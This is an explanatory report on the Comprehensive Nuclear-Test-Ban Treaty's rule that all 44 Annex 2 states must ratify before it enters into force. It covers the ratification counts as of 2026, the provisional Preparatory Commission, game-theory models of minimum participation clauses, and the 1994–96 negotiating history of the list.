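# The Nuclear Test Ban's 44-State Entry-into-Force Rule and Its Provisional Organization

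## The test ban treaty and where it stands in 2026

The Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty (CTBT) bans all nuclear explosions. The United Nations General Assembly adopted it on 10 September 1996, and it opened for signature on 24 September. By November 2026, 188 states had signed it and 179 had ratified it. The treaty is not in force because 44 particular states must all ratify it first, and nine of them have not. Meanwhile, a body in Vienna that its founders meant to be temporary has built most of a worldwide network for detecting nuclear tests, and runs it.

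### What the treaty bans

The Partial Nuclear Test Ban Treaty of 1963 had already outlawed tests above ground, under water and in space. According to *30 years later* (Hall, 2026), the nuclear powers kept testing underground to develop new weapons. The CTBT closes that gap. Its core is Article I, which bans any "nuclear weapon test explosion or any other nuclear explosion" (text published by Justice Canada). Each state promises not to conduct such explosions and to prevent them anywhere under its jurisdiction or control. It also promises not to cause, encourage or take part in a nuclear explosion by anyone else.

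The words "any other" rule out explosions for peaceful purposes such as excavation, and CTBTO's *Text of the Treaty* describes the ban as covering both military and civilian explosions. The treaty has no expiry date. A state that joins cannot attach reservations (exceptions for itself).

The treaty also has no lower limit on size. Robert Floyd, who heads the staff in Vienna, told Chernenko that it forbids every nuclear test explosion, including those too small for the monitoring network to detect. The interview, *«Меня тревожит, когда государства допускают возвращение к ядерным испытаниям»*, was for the Russian newspaper Kommersant in November 2026.

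All of these duties fall on "each State Party", meaning a state for which the treaty is in force. The CTBT has none yet. Accounts of the treaty often blur the distinction between signatories and parties. The Council on Foreign Relations' *Bill Clinton Signs the Comprehensive Nuclear Test Ban Treaty*, for example, describes the treaty as barring "signatory countries" from exploding nuclear devices. This shorthand is harmless enough, but the difficulty with the CTBT is that its signatories are not yet parties.

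### Signature, ratification and entry into force

A state ordinarily joins a treaty of this kind in two steps. It first signs the treaty to show that it intends to join. Later, usually after some domestic approval, it ratifies the treaty, formally consenting to its obligations. The state completes ratification by depositing a document with the treaty's depositary, the UN Secretary-General.

Years can pass between signing and ratification. President Clinton signed the CTBT for the United States on the day it opened for signature, but thirty years later the United States has still not ratified it. Ratification requires 67 votes in the US Senate, according to Kommersant's *МИД РФ счел «туманными» перспективы вступления в силу запрета ядерных испытаний*.

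After signature and ratification comes entry into force, when a treaty becomes legally binding on the states that have ratified it. The CTBT enters into force 180 days after all 44 states listed in its Annex 2 have deposited their ratifications. According to CTBTO's *The Preparatory Commission*, these states took part in the negotiations in 1996 and had nuclear power or research reactors at the time. Until the treaty enters into force, it is not legally binding even on the states that have ratified it.

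Tonga signed and ratified the CTBT on the same day, 7 July 2026, but the Secretary-General issued a separate notice for each act, United Nations' *Tonga: Signature* (2026) and United Nations' *Tonga: Ratification* (2026). Neither notice contains a date on which the treaty takes effect for Tonga, because no such date is known.

On the same day, Tonga also joined the Treaty on the Prohibition of Nuclear Weapons, a later agreement that outlaws the weapons themselves. The United Nations notice *Tonga: Accession* (2026) gives 5 October 2026 as the date that treaty takes effect for Tonga. The prohibition treaty required any fifty states to join before it entered into force, and it takes effect for each later state 90 days after that state deposits its papers. By the autumn, Tonga therefore had binding obligations under the prohibition treaty but not yet under the test ban treaty.

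A signature still has some value. In Africanews' *Experts gather in Namibia for nuclear test verification exercise* (2026), Floyd says that all 188 signatories have agreed to the treaty's object and purpose, which he equates with no further tests. His argument draws on general treaty law and concerns a weaker duty than the one in Article I.

### The monitoring system

To detect nuclear tests, the CTBT provides for an International Monitoring System (IMS) of 337 facilities, comprising 321 monitoring stations and 16 laboratories. The stations use four technologies: seismic stations record vibrations in the ground, hydroacoustic stations record sound in the oceans, infrasound stations record very low-frequency pressure waves in the air, and radionuclide stations sample the air for radioactive traces of an explosion, which the laboratories can then analyse. The data go to the International Data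 Centre in Vienna, where analysts search them for signs of a nuclear explosion and make them available to the signatory states. In July 2026, CTBTO's *Tonga ratifies CTBT completing treaty universalisation* (2026) put the number of certified facilities at 307, about 91 per cent of the planned total. Floyd told Chernenko that the network can detect an explosion equivalent to 500 tonnes of TNT anywhere on Earth; the original aim was 1,000 tonnes, and the Hiroshima bomb was about 15,000. He added that the network will never detect explosions of every size, however small. For very small explosions the treaty relies on other means, the last of which is on-site inspection, which cannot take place until the treaty enters into force.

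### The count in November 2026

The latest totals, from after Tonga's ratification, are 188 signatures and 179 ratifications. Floyd counts 196 states that could join, so eight have not signed. Three of these (India, North Korea and Pakistan) are Annex 2 states. The treaty can enter into force without the other five.

Russia ratified the treaty in 2000 and revoked its ratification in 2023, so totals may differ by one depending on whether they still include Russia. The current figures appear to exclude it. In its announcement on Tonga, the CTBTO gives 179 ratifications in all and nine still missing from Annex 2; only eight would be missing if Russia's ratification still counted. The UN's disarmament office, UNODA, lists the Annex 2 states by name, 35 with a ratification and nine without, including Russia. Kommersant's *Что такое ДВЗЯИ*, an explainer from November 2026, also gives 179 ratifications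 in all and 35 from Annex 2.

That settles the figure of nine. It is only an inference that the 179 excludes Russia, since the CTBTO's announcement does not show how it reached the figure. NTI's *CTBTO Preparatory Commission*, a profile from before Tonga joined, gives 187 signatures and 178 ratifications, which should leave nine states that have signed but not ratified, but it lists ten. Either part of the profile is out of date or its 178 still includes Russia. The first seems likelier, because the other counts consistently treat Russia as a state without a ratification. Some sources also give a figure of 36 Annex 2 ratifications. For example, Kommersant's *Договор, не испытанный временем*, from September 2026, uses it and reports the Russian revocation separately a few sentences later.

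The table below shows the position of the nine holdout states, the Annex 2 states without a ratification in effect. The Korea Times' *UN spotlights nuclear weapon states' refusal to ratify test ban treaty* divides them into signers and non-signers in the same way. The years of the Chinese, Indian, Pakistani and North Korean tests come from Hall, and the year of the last American test comes from Kommersant. For Russia the relevant year is 1990, when the Soviet Union began the moratorium that, according to Kommersant, Russia still observes.

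| Holdout state | Signed? | Ratified? | Last known nuclear test |
|---|---|---|---|
| China | Yes | No | 1996 |
| Egypt | Yes | No | None |
| India | No | No | 1998 |
| Iran | Yes | No | None |
| Israel | Yes | No | None declared |
| North Korea | No | No | 2017 |
| Pakistan | No | No | 1998 |
| Russia | Yes | Ratified in 2000, revoked in 2023 | 1990 (as the Soviet Union) |
| United States | Yes | No | 1992 |

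The last column of the table includes only publicly known tests. In late 2025, President Trump accused Russia and China of testing in secret and announced that the United States would test too. Russia and China deny the accusation, AP reported in April 2026.

Seven of the nine states still missing from the required 44 have nuclear weapons, counting Israel, which does not confirm its arsenal. France and the United Kingdom are the only nuclear-armed states that have ratified the treaty and not withdrawn their ratification. Nearly all of the treaty's 179 ratifications therefore come from states without nuclear weapons.

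Even so, nuclear testing has almost stopped. States carried out more than 2,000 nuclear tests before the treaty opened for signature and fewer than a dozen since. North Korea conducted six of these, and India and Pakistan conducted the rest. Five of the nine holdouts have not tested since the treaty opened, and two of those five, Egypt and Iran, have never tested, so a state's failure to ratify is a poor guide to whether it tests.

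Floyd told Chernenko that another state was close to ratifying and might do so by the end of 2026 or early in 2027. Chernenko had raised the sceptic's view that Tonga's joining changes nothing, because the position of the Annex 2 states stays the same. Floyd answered that the treaty has become practically universal. Both views have merit, because a ratification from outside Annex 2 adds to the ban's political weight but does not bring entry into force closer. Even if one of the missing Annex 2 states ratified, eight others would still have to do so.

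### The CTBTO and its Preparatory Commission

Strictly speaking, the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty Organization (CTBTO) does not exist. Under Article II of the treaty, the states parties establish the organization, and there can be no states parties before the treaty enters into force. News reports still usually call the body in Vienna the CTBTO, and the body uses that name in its own press releases.

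The future organization's Preparatory Commission already exists. The signatory states created it at a meeting in New York on 19 November 1996, eight weeks after the treaty opened for signature, through a separate document, CTBTO's *Resolution Establishing the Preparatory Commission for the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty Organization* (1996). The resolution gives the Commission standing as an international organization and the power to make its own agreements. The Commission has a narrower purpose than the future organization. It is responsible for carrying out "the necessary preparations for the effective implementation" of the treaty and for preparing the first session of the Conference of the States Parties, the assembly in which the treaty's parties will meet.

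Every state that signs the treaty becomes a member of the Commission. Six of the nine holdouts are therefore members, including the United States, Russia and China. India, Pakistan and North Korea have not signed, so they are not members. A permanent staff, the Provisional Technical Secretariat, does the daily work under Executive Secretary Floyd.

The Commission and the future CTBTO are easy to confuse, even for specialists. UNODA describes the Commission's objective as achieving the object and purpose of the treaty and ensuring the implementation of its provisions, but Article II of the treaty uses those words to describe the future CTBTO. The Commission's founding resolution assigns it preparatory work instead.

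In their 1996 resolution, the signatories also set out how the Commission would end. Its assets, obligations and functions pass to the CTBTO at the first session of the Conference of the States Parties, and the Commission lasts until that session closes. According to the CTBTO, the session must open within 30 days of the treaty's entry into force. If the nine holdouts all deposited their ratifications tomorrow, the treaty would take effect 180 days later, and the Commission would last about seven more months in total. The secretariat would drop "Provisional" from its name, a director-general would replace the executive secretary, and the parties would elect an Executive Council of 51 states. But the resolution sets no calendar date and makes no provision for what happens if the ratifications never come, and NTI lists the Commission's duration as "Indefinite".

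In November 2026 some 250 experts rehearsed an inspection in the Namibian desert, searching for evidence of a fictional nuclear test. One team played the inspectors and another the state under inspection. It was the Commission's third large exercise of this kind, after Kazakhstan in 2008 and Jordan in 2014. The Commission will never have the power to carry out real inspections in its own right, because they become possible only when the treaty enters into force, and the Commission hands over to the CTBTO soon afterwards.

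Thirty years of preparation raise two questions. The first is whether the 44-state rule made this provisional arrangement last, or whether the same governments would have stayed out under any rule and left the ban much as it is. The second is what this history implies for international agreements on AI, whose drafters will also have to decide which states must join before the obligations take effect.

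## How the entry-into-force rule works

The treaty's entry-into-force rule consists of one short article, Article XIV, and a list of 44 states in Annex 2. The Centre for International Law's *1996 Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty* (1996) reproduces both in full. Several other articles close off ways that willing states might have got around the list.

### Article XIV, paragraph by paragraph

Under paragraph 1, the treaty enters into force 180 days after ratification by "all States listed in Annex 2". Peru is on that list, so the treaty could not enter into force without its ratification, even if the other 195 eligible states had ratified.

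A listed state must also sign before it ratifies. Under Article XII, only signatories can ratify, and under Article XIII, a state can accede (join in one step, without signing) only after the treaty enters into force. India, Pakistan and North Korea have not signed, so each must sign and then ratify.

Paragraph 1 also sets the earliest possible date for entry into force at two years after the treaty opened for signature, which was 24 September 1998. According to *Article XIV*, part of a US commentary on the treaty that the Federation of American Scientists keeps online, all 44 states would have had to deposit their ratifications by 28 March 1998 to meet that date. The two years were to give the Preparatory Commission time to set up the organization and the monitoring system, and governments time to pass the necessary laws.

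Under paragraph 2, if the treaty is not in force "three years after the date of the anniversary of its opening for signature", a majority of the states that have ratified can ask the UN Secretary-General to convene a conference. The wording could mean four years after opening, since the first anniversary fell in 1997 and three years after that is 2000. According to *A Comprehensive Test Ban Treaty* (1997), a report by Acronym, a disarmament research group that followed the negotiations, British lawyers read it that way. Jaap Ramaker, who chaired the final negotiations, had meant three years. The US commentary also supports three years, based on the negotiating record, and that reading prevailed.

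The conference examines how far the states have met the requirement of paragraph 1, then decides by consensus what measures "consistent with international law" could speed up ratification. According to the US commentary, the conference has no authority to waive any of the 44 ratifications, though it is expected to put political pressure on the states that have yet to ratify. But John Carlson, a former head of Australia's nuclear safeguards office, suggests in *Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty* (2019) that the ratifying states could arguably now interpret their powers more broadly.

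India and others worried in 1996 that "measures" might mean sanctions. Ramaker answered that the paragraph did not refer to Security Council measures under Chapter VII of the UN Charter, which covers enforcement. He added that the article left each state free to decide whether to sign and ratify. According to Acronym, the negotiating committee's report also records that Article XIV places no legally binding obligation on a state outside the treaty, even a listed state that can block the treaty's entry into force by not ratifying.

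Under paragraph 3, the conference process repeats at each later anniversary unless a conference decides otherwise. The ratifying states have chosen to meet every two years. Paragraph 4 invites states that have signed but not ratified to attend as observers. Under paragraph 5, once the treaty is in force, it takes effect for each new member 30 days after that state deposits its papers.

Article XIV does not address what happens if a state revokes its ratification, as Russia did in 2023. Article IX lets states parties withdraw, but the treaty has no states parties yet. The treaty therefore does not settle whether Russia's ratification still counts.

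### How the list of 44 came about

Annex 2 gives a formula and then the names that result from it. A state is on the list if it meets three conditions:

- It was a member of the Conference on Disarmament, the Geneva body that negotiated the treaty, on 18 June 1996.
- It formally took part in the Conference's 1996 session.
- It appears in the International Atomic Energy Agency's table of power reactors (April 1996 edition) or its table of research reactors (December 1995 edition).

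This formula was designed to include eight particular states. Five are the nuclear-weapon states recognized by the Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968 (NPT): China, France, Russia, the United Kingdom and the United States. The other three were the "threshold states" India, Israel and Pakistan, which had stayed outside the NPT and which other governments believed capable of making nuclear weapons. Several governments insisted that the treaty should not enter into force without all eight. According to FAS's *Annex 1 to the Treaty*, another part of the US commentary, other negotiators would not accept a list that looked arbitrary or that stopped at those eight. The formula was a compromise that included the eight but also required 36 other states to ratify.

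The choice of 18 June makes sense because the Conference had decided to admit new members the day before. They included Israel, one of the eight, which a membership list from the previous week would have left out.

The reactor tables connect the list to the treaty's subject, though only indirectly, according to the US commentary. Carlson describes the 44 as the states that negotiators considered capable of producing a nuclear weapon, "essentially all States with power and/or research reactors". That test was broad enough to include Bangladesh, which told the Conference in August 1996 that, as one of the world's poorest countries, it would have to decide on ratification by "budgetary arithmetic".

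The condition that listed states took part in the 1996 session kept the former Yugoslavia off the list. The Conference still held a seat for Yugoslavia but let none of the successor states use it. Listing Yugoslavia might have made signatories seem to recognize the government in Belgrade as its only successor. According to Acronym, the drafters also framed the list to exclude Iraq.

All three conditions refer to dates that had passed, or were about to pass, when the text was final. When an earlier draft tied the list to monitoring stations, India withdrew its own from the treaty's network, but it could not remove itself from an old IAEA table. The list does not change when a state shuts its last reactor or builds its first. It still includes Zaire, which became the Democratic Republic of the Congo in 1997.

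### Why the list cannot be updated

Unlike Annex 2, Annex 1 has a procedure for changes, which the drafters expected it to need. Annex 1 sorts the world's states into six regions for elections to the Executive Council. Under Article II, the Conference of the States Parties can add a state to it by consensus, or by a two-thirds vote if consensus fails, and can make other changes by consensus.

The remaining option is ordinary amendment under Article VII, which opens with the words "At any time after the entry into force of this Treaty". Only a state party may propose an amendment, and states become parties only when the treaty enters into force. States therefore could not use Article VII to shorten the list until every state on it had ratified, when shortening it would no longer serve a purpose.

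Carlson points out that a treaty's provisions normally have no legal effect until it enters into force, so its members cannot use its amendment procedure before then. The Article XIV conferences are an exception, because they exist to deal with the period before entry into force. He thinks it unlikely that their power to "accelerate the ratification process" includes changing the list of 44 states that must ratify.

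Even if Article VII applied today, it would be hard to use. An amendment passes only if a majority of all parties, counting those absent from the meeting, vote for it and none vote against. Every state that voted in favour must then ratify the change. With 179 parties, that would mean at least 90 votes in favour and at least 90 ratifications. FAS notes that each party can therefore stop an amendment in two ways, by voting no or by voting yes and then failing to ratify. The aim was to avoid having some parties under the amended text and others under the old one.

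Article XV prohibits reservations, so a state cannot exempt itself from the rule by ratifying on the condition that the treaty takes effect for it immediately.

### The case for requiring everyone

Economists have developed a serious argument for such a strict rule, mostly in work on environmental treaties. *Formation of international environmental agreements and payoff allocation* (2026) sets out the usual premise that sovereign states join agreements voluntarily, so an agreement lasts only if it is self-enforcing. This means that no member would gain by leaving (internal stability) and no outsider would gain by joining (external stability).

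To see why this is difficult, suppose three states are considering a treaty. Being bound by it lowers a state's payoff by 2, but each bound state raises every state's payoff, including its own, by 1.2.

| Number of states bound | Each bound state gets | Each state outside gets |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | n/a | 0 |
| 1 | −0.8 | 1.2 |
| 2 | 0.4 | 2.4 |
| 3 | 1.6 | n/a |

If all three states are bound, each nets 1.6 (three benefits of 1.2, minus the 2 it gives up by joining). A state that free-rides by staying out while the other two are bound gets 2.4, because it benefits from their restraint and gives up nothing. Whatever the others do, joining means giving up 2 for only 1.2 of extra benefit, so each state is 0.8 better off outside. If all three reason this way, nobody joins and everyone gets 0.

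The standard economic model gives a slightly more hopeful result because it assumes that members act together and reconsider when one leaves. A pair is then stable, because if one state leaves, the other has no reason to continue alone, and the leaver's payoff falls from 0.4 to 0. A group of three is unstable, because a state that leaves can expect the other two to continue, which raises its payoff from 1.6 to 2.4. With these numbers, the stable size is two, whether three states are negotiating or 44. The 2026 paper calls the usual result of such models "grim" and attributes it to free-riding.

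If the treaty has a clause saying that it binds nobody until all three states have ratified, two states can no longer be bound while the third stays outside, so the 2.4 payoff is no longer possible. A state whose two partners have ratified gets 1.6 if it joins and 0 if it refuses, so it joins. Ratifying early is also safe, because if a partner refuses, the treaty never takes effect and the states that ratified have given up nothing.

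Economists call such clauses minimum participation rules. They work somewhat like a crowdfunding campaign that charges backers only if it reaches its target. In *Endogenous minimum participation in international environmental treaties*, Carraro, Marchiori and Oreffice (2009) ask why countries with an incentive to free-ride would agree to "tie their hands" with one. In the example, each state gives up its own chance of 2.4 so that the others give up theirs. *Reaching for the Threshold* (2025) stresses instead that states hesitate because they do not know whether others will cooperate.

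A further reason applies to arms treaties. In the example, an outsider only fails to contribute, but a rival that keeps testing may build better weapons and leave the states that stopped worse off than before. A government that fears this will want to know that it won't be bound while a rival remains free to test. The 44-state rule guarantees this for rivals on the list, which gives a nuclear power reason to want the rule.

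The argument is weaker in practice for the test ban, for two reasons. First, the three states in the example cooperate because a refusal would leave them all with nothing, but nearly all nuclear-armed states have stopped testing without the treaty in force, and the monitoring network is running. A holdout already has much of the benefit of other states' restraint, so it gives up less by refusing than the example suggests. Second, a single state's refusal is decisive only when every other listed state has ratified. Nine have not, so any one of them can correctly say that its own ratification would not bring the treaty into force.

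### When one state will not join

So far in the example, all three states want the treaty once free-riding is impossible. Suppose instead that one state would lose 4 by being bound, perhaps because its weapons laboratories rely on testing or its parliament dislikes the treaty. With all three bound, it would get 3.6 in benefits and lose 4, a net loss of 0.4. It therefore refuses, and under the three-state rule everyone gets 0.

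A threshold of two would have let the two willing states go ahead without the reluctant one. Each would have received 2.4 and given up 2, for a net gain of 0.4, and the reluctant state would have received 2.4 without joining. Under the strict rule, all three lose these gains. The rule was meant to discourage free-riding, but here it leaves the two willing states worse off because the reluctant state is not bluffing.

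The better threshold for the two willing states therefore depends on how likely they think the third is to be willing too. The three-state rule gives them 1.6 each if it is willing and 0 if it is not. A two-state threshold gives them 0.4 each in either case, assuming the third state always free-rides. The three-state rule has the higher expected payoff if they put the chance that the third state is willing above 25 per cent (0.4 divided by 1.6).

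The other two states might also offer the reluctant state compensation for its consent. Anything above 0.4 would cover its loss, and they stand to gain 3.2 between them, so a deal is possible. But the reluctant state can work this out too, and it may hold out for nearly the whole 3.2. Another drawback of a veto is therefore that it gives even a state that would accept a small offer a reason to demand a large one.

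In the model of minimum participation by Carraro and colleagues, countries choose the threshold themselves, and some stay outside the resulting coalition. *Endogenous Minimum Participation in International Environmental Agreements* (McEvoy, Cherry and Stranlund, 2015) shows that in theory players who vote on the threshold will choose an efficient coalition size, and it tests the predictions in economic experiments. In both models the threshold is a variable to set with care, and neither model offers general support for naming 44 states and requiring all of them to ratify.

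Governments' preferences on entry-into-force rules also vary with their bargaining position. A survey of climate negotiators, *Minimum Participation Rules in International Environmental Agreements* (2015), found that small countries with little bargaining power tended to favour large minimum memberships. In the test ban talks, by contrast, some of the strongest states wanted the strictest rule. Climate negotiators may be a poor guide to the test ban, since a small country's worry about paying for a large polluter differs from a nuclear power's worry about a rival's weapons.

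### Forty-four chances of a refusal

In the three-state example, only one state could block the treaty, but any of 44 could block the CTBT, so small doubts about each add up quickly. Suppose that each listed state is 95 per cent likely to ratify, independently of the others. The chance that all of them ratify is then 0.95⁴⁴, or about 10 per cent. The table compares this with a list of nine, roughly the number of states whose testing was really in question.

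| Chance that each state ratifies | All of 9 ratify | All of 44 ratify |
|---|---|---|
| 99% | 91% | 64% |
| 98% | 83% | 41% |
| 95% | 63% | 10% |

For an even chance that all 44 states ratify, each would have to be about 98.4 per cent likely to do so, and few predictions about national parliaments deserve that much confidence. If each state were 95 per cent likely to ratify, the chance of all 44 ratifying would be about 10 per cent, while the chance of at least 40 ratifying would be about 93 per cent. But a rule requiring any 40 might have let the treaty enter into force without the states that mattered most, which is why several governments would not have accepted it.

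These figures should not be read as a forecast, because some states wait for others to act first. Carlson has "no doubt" that American ratification would move other holdouts, especially China. In an Obama-era analysis, the Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation also described some states as linking their ratification to that of the United States. The pattern extends beyond nuclear treaties. Mershon Center's *The Power of One Country to Influence Treaty Ratification* (2019) reports research on how nations follow one another in ratifying agreements.

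When states wait for others to ratify first, the treaty's chance of entering into force can rise or fall. If each state is 95 per cent likely to ratify, the chance that all 44 do is about 10 per cent when they decide independently, but 95 per cent in the extreme case where 43 simply copy the 44th. But a refusal by the United States may also lead several others to refuse. Worse, if two rivals will each ratify only after the other, both stay out of a treaty that both would accept.

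The strict rule was supposed to prevent this by removing most of the danger of ratifying first, since a state that does so is not bound until its rivals are. But the rule also removes most of the disadvantage of waiting, because the treaty cannot start without the waiting state. A key question for any attempt to bring the treaty into force early, according to Carlson, is whether starting without certain states would increase or reduce the pressure on them to ratify. The simple models cannot be used to answer it, since the answer depends on how much a particular government minds being outside the treaty.

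Most of the 44 states that must ratify the treaty were already unlikely to test nuclear weapons. Carlson counts 35 of them as non-nuclear-weapon members of the NPT, which have promised not to acquire nuclear weapons and so cannot lawfully test them. In his view, making the test ban wait for these 35 "achieves little in terms of value-added". The states that matter most are the other nine: the five recognized nuclear-weapon states, plus India, Israel, Pakistan and North Korea. His count is from 2019. When the list was drafted, North Korea was still in the NPT, which it had joined in 1985, and it announced its withdrawal only in 2003.

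By coincidence, 35 listed states also have a ratification in effect today. Of these, 33 are among Carlson's 35, and the other two are France and the United Kingdom. Carlson's group also includes Egypt and Iran, which have not ratified the CTBT.

The overlap gives a rough measure of how much the long list has hindered the treaty's entry into force. Requiring ratification by 35 states that were already under a ban meant that 35 more states could block the treaty, and two of them, Egypt and Iran, still have not ratified. If the list had included only Carlson's nine, the treaty would not need those two ratifications, but it would still lack seven others.

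## How the negotiators arrived at the list of 44

The Conference on Disarmament works by consensus, so any member can block a decision. When talks on the test ban opened there in January 1994, diplomats gave little thought to entry into force. They expected the rule to settle itself at the end, as it had in the talks on the Chemical Weapons Convention. The United Nations' *Disarmament Conference Hears Further Calls for Rapid Conclusion of Nuclear Test-Ban Treaty* (1996) shows that speakers from India, Australia, South Africa and Japan still expected this two years later. By June 1996, entry into force was the most contentious issue in the talks.

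Rebecca Johnson, a disarmament analyst who followed the negotiations in Geneva, wrote a detailed history of them for UNIDIR, the UN's disarmament research institute. She interviewed several of the ambassadors and quotes many of the working papers. She considers the final rule a mistake, so her judgments of its supporters call for more caution than the dates she gives and the documents she quotes.

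### Numbers and lists

Earlier arms treaties were easier to bring into force. The Partial Test Ban Treaty needed ratification only by the three states that negotiated it. The NPT needed ratification by three nuclear powers and any 40 other states, and the Chemical Weapons Convention by any 65 states. China and France did not join the NPT until 1992, 22 years after it took effect, so a rule requiring their ratification would have delayed it by at least that long.

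Negotiators initially split into two camps over how the test ban should enter into force. One wanted it to take effect once a set number of states had ratified it, and some versions of this proposal also required ratification by the five recognized nuclear-weapon states. The other wanted to require ratification by every state on a list that would also include India, Israel and Pakistan.

| Government | States that would have to ratify | Could the treaty start without India, Israel and Pakistan? |
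|---|---|---|
| Japan | Any 30 | Yes |
| Australia, Indonesia | Any 60 | Yes |
| Sweden | 40, including the five recognized nuclear-weapon states | Yes |
| United States | The five recognized nuclear-weapon states, plus a number such as 40 | Yes |
| Russia | 65, including every state with reactors or a nuclear research programme | No |
| Britain, France | All members of the Conference on Disarmament | No, once Israel became a member |
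| China | All members of the Conference, plus every state with reactors | No |

Australia argued that requiring a simple number of ratifications suited a treaty meant to treat all states alike, and that no single government could then block it from taking effect. Michael Weston, the British ambassador, answered in January 1994 that a number gave "no guarantee of adherence by all—or indeed any" of the countries that mattered. He added that the Conference worked by consensus, so its members could fairly be expected to ratify what they had all agreed, which assumed that India would agree to the text.

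The British and French list also depended on the Conference admitting Israel, and the United States was blocking new members because Iraq was among them. In an oral history published by ADST, Stephen Ledogar, then the American ambassador, says a White House official telephoned him at two in the morning on the day the Conference was due to approve the expansion. The official asked why he was rewarding a country the United States had just fought. The dispute continued, and by the end of 1994 Britain and France had switched to Russia's idea of a list based on reactors.

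*The Treaty Provisions*, an earlier account from Johnson's own Acronym Institute, describes all of these lists as thin camouflage for a demand that eight states ratify: the five recognized nuclear-weapon states and the three threshold states.

### Ways round a missing ratification

The United States insisted on ratification by the five nuclear-weapon states but worried that a longer list would be hard to complete. Its delegation suggested two ways to make such a list less strict. The treaty could enter into force once 95 per cent of the listed states had ratified, or it could provide for a waiver conference. If the treaty was not in force two years after opening for signature, the states that had ratified could meet, waive the missing ratifications and establish the organization. American delegates also thought the conference would put pressure on other states to ratify, because a state that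 stayed away would lose influence over appointments.

Many delegations liked the idea of a waiver conference, but few liked the condition that it could act only if all five recognized nuclear-weapon states had already ratified. Mexico called this "multi-hostage taking", since any of the five could still block the treaty. China complained that it discriminated against the five, presumably because the waiver could excuse any state except them. Britain, France and Russia were sceptical of waivers in general for most of 1995.

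Australia drew on a different model, the 1967 Treaty of Tlatelolco, which made Latin America and the Caribbean a nuclear-weapon-free zone. Its conditions for entry into force were as demanding as the CTBT's, since every state in the zone had to ratify the treaty and outside powers had to ratify two protocols. But each state that ratified could waive these conditions for itself and be bound at once. This mattered because Brazil and Argentina were competing to develop nuclear technology, and nobody could predict what Cuba would do. Their neighbours used the waiver, and the treaty began operating in April 1968. Australia proposed that the CTBT should list the essential states but give every ratifying state the same right to waive the conditions for itself.

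The main objection concerned verification. Each member of the Tlatelolco treaty made its own arrangements with the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), so the treaty could work for a few states at a time. The test ban needed a shared worldwide monitoring network, which a handful of states could hardly set up one by one. Australia suggested relying on national monitoring until the whole treaty took effect. Some non-aligned governments thought this defeated the purpose of a multilateral treaty, and the proposal did not last long into 1996.

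In February 1996 Australia and Iran each presented a complete model treaty. Australia's listed the Conference's roughly 75 members and observers, and revived the waiver conference without the American condition. Iran's required any 65 of the 68 states that had nuclear technology or once had it, a threshold that matched the American figure of 95 per cent, rounded up. Delegates soon pointed out that the three states not required could be nuclear powers.

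Austria proposed letting states apply the treaty provisionally. If the treaty was not in force two years after the first ratification, the states that had ratified it could decide together to apply all or part of it among themselves. They would agree on how to pay for verification and could start the monitoring network. Austria had first suggested this in June 1995, when it attracted little attention, and proposed it again in early 1996.

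The United States objected most strongly. It argued that provisional application lacked full legal force, so members could not deal properly with a suspected violation. They could inspect a site only if the suspected state cooperated, which was unlikely. Other delegations asked about states that had ratified but voted against provisional application. Pakistan, for example, might ratify on the understanding that nothing would bind it before India joined, and then lose the vote. The American objection was strong on inspections but much weaker on monitoring, since the monitoring network has operated for decades without even provisional application.

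### The attempt to name eight states

In January 1996, India proposed that the treaty should enter into force only after all its parties had committed to eliminating nuclear weapons within ten years. It argued that a test ban alone would freeze weapons development at different levels and preserve the lead of the five recognized nuclear-weapon states.

India also wanted to ban subcritical tests, which use nuclear materials but produce no nuclear yield. A former disarmament adviser to New Zealand, writing in The Strategist, lists this and the treaty's lack of a disarmament timetable as India's two main objections. The five nuclear-weapon states would not concede either point. Ledogar recalls that they had been meeting privately to agree on what the treaty would still allow them to do, including simulated tests.

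On 4 March the British delegation tried to avoid euphemism by suggesting a rule that covered every state on the IAEA list with no treaty obligation to forgo nuclear weapons. Eight states met that description. Britain never formally proposed the idea, but Pakistan put it into the negotiating text.

Few states wanted a list of only eight, made up of the five nuclear-weapon states plus India, Israel and Pakistan. Japan and South Africa feared that it would give those three a recognized status alongside the five. Egypt and other Arab states would accept nothing that seemed to legitimize Israel's weapons. Israel was willing to be one of more than 40 listed states but not one of eight, because such a short list would have undercut its silence about its arsenal. India and China called the formula discriminatory, and some of the five disliked being grouped with the other three. These objections explain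 why the final list needed to include so many states that nobody feared would test.

### The list of monitoring hosts

In late May no option had clearly more support than the others. On 28 May Ramaker, the Dutch ambassador chairing the talks, issued a complete draft treaty with a list nobody had formally proposed. The draft required ratification by the 37 states due to host either a primary seismic station or a radionuclide laboratory. Accounts differ on whether the idea came from Britain or Canada. The reasoning was that a government willing to host part of the verification system had already made a kind of commitment to the treaty.

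Ramaker told Johnson in 2001 that he had meant the list as a placeholder. China and Russia had insisted they would not work from any draft without a strict rule, and he feared a rejection would send the talks back to the start. He chose a formula that belonged to no delegation, hoping the others would negotiate something better. Dutch officials said much the same privately at the time. In public, however, Ramaker told the Conference that the formula "seems to indicate the way forward".

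Russia's ambassador, Grigori Berdennikov, promptly declared the article satisfactory and final, and China and Pakistan endorsed it. Mexico objected that it gave a veto to small states that had not taken part in the negotiations. The scientists designing the network warned against tying their work to a political dispute. Soon afterwards two more countries added stations, which showed the problem with basing a fixed list on a network that was still changing.

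India called the tactic coercive and threatened to withdraw its facilities, which it did on 26 June. The treaty's tables still mark the sites of India's four stations as "to be determined".

### Why three nuclear powers held out for a strict rule

Britain, China and Russia pressed hardest for a rule that included the threshold states, with support from Pakistan and Egypt. China did not want India to gain equal status or become a serious nuclear competitor. China's ambassador, Sha Zukang, later confirmed to Johnson that binding the three threshold states had been very important to China. But he never described this as a condition for joining, although he did describe the rules for inspections that way.

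Russia had less to fear from India. Johnson suggests in the UNIDIR history that Moscow mainly wanted to ensure that China joined, and China might refuse to join without India. The contributor to The Strategist, who drew on conversations with Australian, New Zealand and Indian diplomats, likewise writes that Moscow would not join without China's acquiescence.

A former US official told Johnson in 2002 that Russia had privately softened its position during the deadlock over entry into force. According to the official, Russia sent the United States a memo proposing that, if the Conference could not finish by September 1996, the five nuclear-weapon states should conclude the treaty among themselves and then open it to others. If this account is correct, Russia could have accepted a treaty that began without India, Israel or Pakistan.

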